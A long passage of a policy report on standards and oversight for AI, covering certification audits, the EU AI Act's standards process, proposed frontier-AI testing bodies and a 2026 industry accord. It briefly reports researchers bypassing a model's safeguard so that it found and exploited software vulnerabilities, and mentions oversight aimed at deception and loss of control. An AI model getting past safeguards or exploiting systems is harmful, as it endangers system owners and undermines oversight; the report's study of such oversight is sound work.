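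In both studies, the companies chose whether to seek a certificate. A well-run company may find certification easier and also pollute less, and researchers can never be sure they have accounted for every such difference.

Olivier Boiral studied nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found that much of their compliance was ceremonial, with documents that had little connection to daily work. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese companies certified under ISO's quality standards and found that they put more effort into complying when their customers cared about compliance, monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. The certifiers' checks had evidently left some companies free to do the minimum.

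### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat offered a rare chance to test whether different arrangements make auditors report more honestly. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their waste water and air emissions. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

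*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution board at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated some of the auditors' measurements to find the true level of pollution.

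| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central fund |
| **Average fee** | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| **Repeat measurements** | Only to measure results, without the auditors' knowledge | 20% of readings, as the auditors knew |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
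| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old system, a suspicious number of pollution readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system reported readings 50% to 70% higher. By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

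Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to a level that about 58% of plants exceeded. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

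Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. A higher fee alone would not have stopped a plant from paying for a favourable report, and even with some repeat measurements, an auditor who wanted to be hired again would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. Their other evidence suggests that the reward for accuracy helped on its own.

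As Duflo and colleagues point out, companies certified under ISO 14001 also choose and pay their auditors, and the same is true under ISO/IEC 42001. A body that assigned certifiers to AI developers at random and paid them from a common fund would remove one reason for certifiers to be lenient. But the Gujarat pollution board's enforcement power would be harder to copy. The board could already close a plant or cut off its electricity, so more truthful reports made a penalty more likely. A developer that loses an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose some customers but can continue to train and release models.

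The engineers in Gujarat also knew what to measure. They could take a sample from the same pipe a few days after the auditor and expect a similar result. But two teams testing a model for dangerous capabilities may get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A second auditor could more easily recheck a developer's records, and at least find out whether the first had read them.

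### Standards for frontier AI

The joint ISO and IEC committee had 61 projects under way in 2025. The newer ones include work on AI incident reporting and the risks of generative AI, and a series on testing AI systems. None of the new areas in the committee's plan is specific to frontier AI. One working group listed a "potential AGI related topic" among subjects for five or more years ahead, but several AI companies are trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) sooner than that.

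w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* reports that in April 2026 Singapore proposed a common method for testing generative AI, and that the committee was to discuss it at its meeting in Singapore that week. The proposal draws on Singapore's own testing tools and covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A shared method would make developers' results easier to compare, even without a pass mark. But if the project took 36 months, the standard would not appear until 2029.

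Frontier models are also harder to write tests for than systems built for one task. A company testing software that reads X-rays knows what the software is for and can compare its answers with those of doctors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues that the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models are much harder to specify in advance. The Forum is funded by frontier developers, who have an interest in avoiding rigid tests, but the point is sound. A list of dangerous tasks written in 2023 would have missed much of what AI agents could do with tools three years later.

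Developers have instead written their own safety frameworks, which typically name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. The frameworks cover threats that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention, such as help with biological weapons. Risk management standards draw on older industries' experience in assessing risks and assigning responsibility, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that their application to frontier AI remains limited.

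Work on a standard for frontier AI risks began outside the joint committee. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American national standards body ANSI, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join. INCITS, an American standards developer, is drafting the standard with support from the Frontier Model Forum. It will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. An American committee can probably agree on a text sooner than 49 countries can, and ISO and the IEC allow a national member to submit an existing standard directly for an international vote. Other governments might then object to being asked to approve an American text whose main supporters include American AI developers.

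### Government safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test frontier models and employ specialists who might otherwise work for the developers. Fort argues that these institutes should help write international standards. The institutes have technical expertise but do not depend on AI sales, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together a country's companies and researchers. Unlike ISO, they do not need income from selling standards.

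Fort compares three groups of countries that could cooperate through their institutes. The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration have similar aims and could move quickly on difficult questions such as safety thresholds, but countries outside the group would have little reason to regard the result as legitimate. A group that included China and the United States might manage a narrower standard, for example on responding to accidents. The full membership of the ISO and IEC committee would bring the most legitimacy but would be slower and have less expertise. Fort would use all three groups, for different kinds of standard.

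*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also reports an argument that the institutes could work faster than ISO and the IEC but might seem less legitimate. The institutes are exposed to politics as well. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. A company that built its testing around an institute's advice could find that the institute's priorities had changed after an election, while an ISO standard stays in force until the committee revises or withdraws it.

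Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies standardise well-established matters, while newer organisations that can revise documents quickly write the detailed technical specifications. They base this on a case study of bias in language models, which they do not claim represents every risk. Tests for bias are hard to agree on partly because societies disagree about what is fair. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help build a biological weapon, so the main difficulty in testing for that is measurement. The case for leaving tests to specialists is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for bias.

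### Starting with management

Developers can adopt a management standard before anyone has agreed on how to test a frontier model. The standard does not become obsolete with each new model, since a company should always know who approved a release and what they had read beforehand. The records it requires can also help an investigator after an accident. If staff had reported a danger and a manager had ignored it, the records should make that harder to deny.

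A developer with weak targets gets the same certificate as one with strict targets, so critics can argue that it mainly rewards good paperwork. A government under pressure to act might also accept it in place of a test. The studies of ISO 14001 suggest that certification has some value, because certified plants did cut their emissions more. But an outsider can't conclude from the certificate alone that a developer's targets are strict or that its product would pass a test. Even if the bicycle helmet maker held an ISO 9001 certificate, its customers would still want to know that the helmet had passed the drop test.

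Developers could make their certificates more informative without waiting for a new standard by publishing their statement of applicability, their audit report and the results they require of a model before release. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require them to publish any of these. In the example of the two chatbots, publishing the 99% and 80% thresholds would show customers a difference that the certificates do not.

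## European standards for the AI Act: giving voluntary standards legal force

Developers can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 without breaking the law. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is legally binding but relies on voluntary standards for much of its technical detail. It places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or controls the timing of lift doors. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

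The EU took this method from product safety law, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated general requirements and left the details to standards bodies. A law might require toys to be safe, for example, while a standard describes the tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three recognised European bodies to write a standard.
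2. Experts draft it, interested parties comment in a public enquiry, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses whether the text covers the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

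National standards bodies then adopt the text and remove any conflicting standards of their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*.

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. The first follows a harmonised standard on data quality, so a regulator who doubts its data has to explain what is wrong with them. The second uses its own method, as the Act allows, and has to convince the regulator that the method is good enough. Even if its software is just as good, it has to pay for extra evidence, which the regulator may reject. Providers of facial recognition and other biometric systems have a further reason to use the standards, because they must hire an outside assessor unless they apply the standards in full.

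Europe has about 27,000 standards, of which some 3,650 are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*.

### Purchasing and trade rules

Governments can also give a standard force by buying only products that meet it. Under EU procurement law, a public hospital ordering X-ray software can ask for compliance with a European standard, but must also accept an equivalent. Suppliers usually find it easier to follow the standard than to prove equivalence. The American purchasing rule for OSI worked similarly, but OSI still failed because few other buyers wanted it.

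Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that makes mandatory product rules must base them on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2002, Peru won a case under this rule against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

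An ISO standard can therefore matter in a trade dispute even if no country has written it into law. But only governments can bring such cases, and the complaining government has to show that the international standard would have achieved the other government's aim. The agreement is also limited to goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI model that customers use over the Internet.

### One standard in three and a half years

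Two of the three European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Companies take part through national committees, such as Luxembourg's, which ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describes. The AI Standards Hub reports that hundreds of experts from 35 countries participate.

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, the request covers ten fields, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the deadline. They had announced in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025), but in June the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

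The Commission had expected the problems. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in their level of detail, their structure and the way they fitted together. Seven Commission officials observe the committee and explain the law to the experts, but they do not write or vote on the standards.

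In October 2026, the Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers of high-risk systems who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system. All the other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026. A provider that follows EN 18286 must still prove, without a harmonised standard, that its data are suitable and its system is accurate.

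The first standard took about three years and five months from the original request. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, so this was relatively quick, but the Commission had allowed less than two years for the whole set.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different aims. Using ISO/IEC 42001 could have given the EU a management standard sooner.

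A bank's lending software might wrongly refuse 200 creditworthy people, most of them from one ethnic minority. ISO defines risk in relation to the bank's own objectives, so the bank might rate this risk low if it loses little business and few people complain. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the bank nothing. The impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires should reveal that harm, but the bank decides how much weight to give it against its other objectives.

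If another government complained at the WTO that the EU had ignored an international standard, the EU could use the same reasoning to argue that ISO/IEC 42001 was inappropriate for its aim. This argument would probably be stronger than the one about sardines, because labels naming the species and its origin could have protected consumers from confusion without a ban.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the regulation's preamble gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

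The postponement has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the high-risk requirements for it take effect generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it makes such a change.

The late standards also show a weakness in the method. If lawmakers wait for standards, companies that dislike the coming duties have little reason to hurry the committee, whether or not any of them has held it back. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again, in which case companies will face the duties without the presumption of conformity. They now have more reason to want the committee to finish.

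### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. No harmonised standard could have been ready by then at the usual pace, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until there is one. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

The Commission's AI Office started the drafting in September 2024 and appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead it. Around 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers and campaign groups, could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. The drafting took less than ten months because a small group wrote the text and did not need national standards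 bodies to agree to it.

All providers of general-purpose models can use the code's chapters on transparency and copyright. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. Developers that sign this chapter commit to evaluating their models for these dangers, normally with outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They must also decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They still propose their own thresholds, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but they have to justify them to a public authority.

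Some of the wording needed interpretation more than a year later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which developers assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist that can help an official find out who was supposed to stop a dangerous release, but not whether the release was dangerous.

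Twenty-six companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed either. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

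The table compares the code with the two management standards.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote it** | Joint committee of ISO and the IEC | Joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| **Whom it is for** | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models |
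| **Effect under the AI Act** | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | Providers can use it to show compliance, but it gives no presumption |

The Commission could give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting it in an implementing act, a type of binding decision. In February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain its reasoning on this, according to Digital Policy Alert.

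### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order providers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

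The largest fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. If the Commission detected one breach in four and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €150 million. A breach that saved the developer €200 million would still be profitable, unless the Commission also took the model off the market. Being forced to withdraw a model is therefore probably the greater threat to the largest developers, though it would also hurt European businesses that use the model.

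The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent requests for information about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, reportedly to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. They are only a preliminary step, and the Commission has yet to show that it would withdraw a model that many customers depend on.

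### Private committees and questions of rights

The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their providers to examine their data for bias, but it sets no numerical limits. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women, so that the women's rate is 80% of the men's. The tool would pass a standard that required at least 80% and fail one that required 90%. A third standard might let each provider choose and document its own limit. The choice of standard affects who gets a job interview, and critics object to a private committee making it.

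Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthen this objection. In the first case, the builder James Elliott Construction sued its stone supplier after the stone beneath a Dublin building swelled and cracked it. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and in 2016 the court held that the standard was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. In the second case, the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had asked the Commission for four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because they were under copyright, but in March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

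The Commission replies that it, not the committee, decides whether a standard gains legal effect. It checks that tests are reproducible and that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Governments and the European Parliament can object after citation, and anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Companies can also comply in another way.

These are real safeguards, and the Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as unsuitable. But it reviews a standard after the experts have made most of the choices, and it does not interfere in technical content that satisfies the law. If the law allows both the 80% and the 90% limits, the committee's preference is likely to stand. Rejecting a standard also prolongs the delay that led the EU to postpone the duties.

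The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. In early 2026, it was not planning to do so for the AI Act and was considering guidance instead. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends using such specifications only in exceptional cases and wants clearer safeguards for transparency and participation. Shifting the drafting from a committee to the Commission would not by itself open it to the public.

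The court's rulings have also left drafting closed to the public. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the right to see it does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of EU standardisation that would make harmonised standards free to read online and cut the average drafting time to four years. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. Free access would save small companies from having to buy the text, but it would not help a campaigner find out why the committee chose 80%.

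### Who has the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society, according to the group's questions to the European Commission (2025).

The Commission answered the later complaint by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This count may differ from the campaigners' because they identified only some of the hundreds of participants, or because some consultants described themselves as independent. Neither count is conclusive, because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

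Researchers could measure companies' influence in the IETF because its mailing lists are public. Outsiders cannot do the same for JTC 21. Counting participants would be a poor substitute, because one engineer paid to write drafts full time may have more effect than several volunteers who join an occasional call.

Companies have a good claim to take part, because they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure. Experts could name their employers, and consultants their clients, without anyone having to leave. The European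 Ombudsman announced in November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), that she had asked the Commission for more openness.

Groups outside the large companies do hold some important positions. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, the first to gain legal effect. Even so, the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, which SBS issued with two other business groups in December 2026, calls for stronger representation of small firms. EU grants to SBS, ANEC, the trade unions and an environmental coalition total about €4.2 million a year on average, which has to cover their work on standards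 for every industry.

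## Proposed standards and oversight bodies for frontier AI

The European Commission can have a frontier model withdrawn from sale in the EU, but not elsewhere. In 2023, two groups of researchers proposed bodies that would cover more countries. Most later proposals come from developers and governments. They differ mainly over who would supervise the body, whether it would have access to models before release, and what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

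### Designs from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts and governments agree on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would develop or acquire advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them. An AI Safety Project, on the scale of a physics laboratory such as CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and models to study.

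The commission could do much of its work from published research, and the UN's new scientific panel already does some of that work. The safety project would need developers to hand over their models. Ho and colleagues warned that the project might also draw safety researchers away from those developers.

Trager, Harack and colleagues gave more attention to enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies:

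1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's regulator is doing this properly.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them specialised chips.

Aviation already has a similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation regulators against international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe each airline was. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

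A trade ban would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation, because a plane's airline is easy to identify, while a gearbox carries no trace of the AI model that helped design it. The ban would also need large markets among the certified countries. If the United States and China both stayed out, the other countries would have to turn away goods from the world's two largest economies.

### Hassabis's testing body

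In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model without a new institution. According to TechCentral, the commerce secretary placed two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found vulnerabilities in a program and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that competitors' weaker models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or established procedure.

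The next month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most capable models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception or risky autonomous behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding because, Hassabis wrote, the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

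Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The voluntary stage has the same weakness as the broadcasters' power limit. Suppose a new model stays ahead of its competitors for 120 days. A developer that delays the release by 30 days for tests loses a quarter of that lead, and a competitor can avoid the loss by skipping the tests. The delay is shorter if the testers work while the company prepares the release. Hassabis also expected prestige to attract developers, since an invitation to be tested would mark a company as important. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed his plan within a day, but it did not yet require anything of them.

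Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecommunications regulator, was sceptical of the voluntary approach. Without penalties, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He pointed to international standard-setters for banking and anti-money-laundering, which he thought had worked because breaking their rules had real consequences.

A compulsory American test could keep an untested Chinese model off the US market but not out of other countries. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody could recall it. The test would also have left the US government free to impose export controls, as it did in June. African governments would have no say in the body, as *TechCentral* noted from South Africa, though the body's tests might determine which models reached them.

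### What FINRA depends on

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. It writes rules, examines brokers before they can practise, inspects firms, and fines, suspends or expels those that break the rules. The firms pay for it through fees.

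FINRA's predecessor began under a 1938 law that let brokers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Firms could stay out, but members could refuse to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other. In 1983, Congress required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. If FINRA bars a broker for stealing from clients, he cannot move to a competitor, because competitors are also members and must not employ him. If membership were voluntary, his firm could resign and keep trading.

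The SEC both restrains and protects FINRA. Most FINRA rules need the SEC's approval, so FINRA's largest members cannot simply write rules to suit themselves. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Supervision also affects whether competitors may set rules together, since antitrust law forbids many agreements between them. In 1963, the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to an outside broker without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975, the court rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them.

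Compulsory membership and a public regulator make FINRA's penalties effective, but only when its examiners find the offence. Its examiners and the SEC's both visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage over the years without finding his fraud, which he ran in a part of the business that FINRA did not oversee.

### The copies

Google's policy paper proposes a body modelled on FINRA, with a smaller role than the one Hassabis proposed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes this body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would certify to FARO that they had met the requirements. Established audit firms would check developers once a year, at first only on whether each company had followed its own stated process.

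OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

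The companies had originally wanted federal supervision. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The fullest public account of the plan is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. It adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

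SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some group members thought CAISI had too few resources. Candidates for the top posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who as a White House adviser had said there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. The group had not yet approached every candidate.

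The table compares the three plans with FINRA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | FARO | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must take part** | Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Developers releasing a significantly more capable model | Not decided |
| **Public supervisor** | SEC | US government | US government | None |
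| **How it checks** | Inspects firms and their records | Tests models before release | Developers certify themselves; audit firms check yearly | Sets rules for outside testers and auditors; may also test |
| **Main sanction** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no deployment in the US | No discretionary power to block a release | Not announced |

Hassabis's plan would resemble FINRA if its second stage became law. SAFA has neither compulsory membership nor a public regulator. The brokers' association could deny discounts to outsiders even before Congress made membership compulsory, but SAFA's founders have announced nothing similar. They also expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them if their models became capable enough.

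Relying on a few companies for funding could also make it harder for a standards body to judge them impartially. FINRA has 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, each could take away a third of the budget by leaving, which could put pressure on SAFA when it judged their models.

Competitors outside the group have the opposite objection, that SAFA might have too much power. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A $10 million test would be a minor expense for Google but might be more than a small company could afford, so he has reason to ask who decides which models need one. A supervisor such as the SEC could hear his complaint, but SAFA, as reported, has no supervisor. The group had not announced a launch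 by early December 2026.

### An agency or an accounting board

Anthropic wants a government agency that could test frontier models and block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also proposes assigning assessors to developers at random, which would remove one of the incentives for leniency found among auditors in Gujarat. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's main testing centre but does not say whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. In 2023, Microsoft proposed a body to license both the most capable models and the data centres used to train them.

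Meta rejects reviews of models before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and help from technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but they would have no power to stop it.

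In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) doubts that a federal AI agency could be independent. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. He sees the same problem in the Treasury's proposal for a FINRA for AI, because the body would report to a Treasury official whom the president could dismiss. The point also applies to FINRA itself, since the SEC, which oversees it, is one of those agencies.

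Gadinis would model an AI standards body on the bodies that write accounting standards. In 1973, the accounting profession set up an international committee in London. He describes it as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001, it became a board whose members worked full time, gave up their positions at other firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

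An AI board of this kind could set requirements without depending on the goodwill of one president or three developers. But a private board depends heavily on public law, as accounting standards show. Companies follow those standards because securities regulators and legislatures require them to, and the London committee reformed itself because the SEC withheld recognition. An AI board would need some government to require its standards, or at least to refuse to recognize them until the board was independent.

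American states could do this before Congress does. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Gadinis wrote in September that California had "registered the inspectors" the previous week, and asked what standard they were supposed to inspect against. Without a common standard, auditors can check whether a developer met its own commitments, as an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 does, but not whether those commitments were sufficient.

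OpenAI wants every state law on frontier AI to require independent audits, a published safety framework and incident reports, and sees these laws as a step towards a national standard. Anthropic opposes letting a federal law override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. If two large states adopted different audit standards before there was a national one, a developer would have to pay for two audits or follow the stricter standard, unless the states agreed to accept each other's auditors.

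### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The accord gives no agency a right to examine the companies' models.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems. A separate internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

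On 3 December, the companies met with the administration's AI task force and accepted dates for these steps. The table lists the dates from the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
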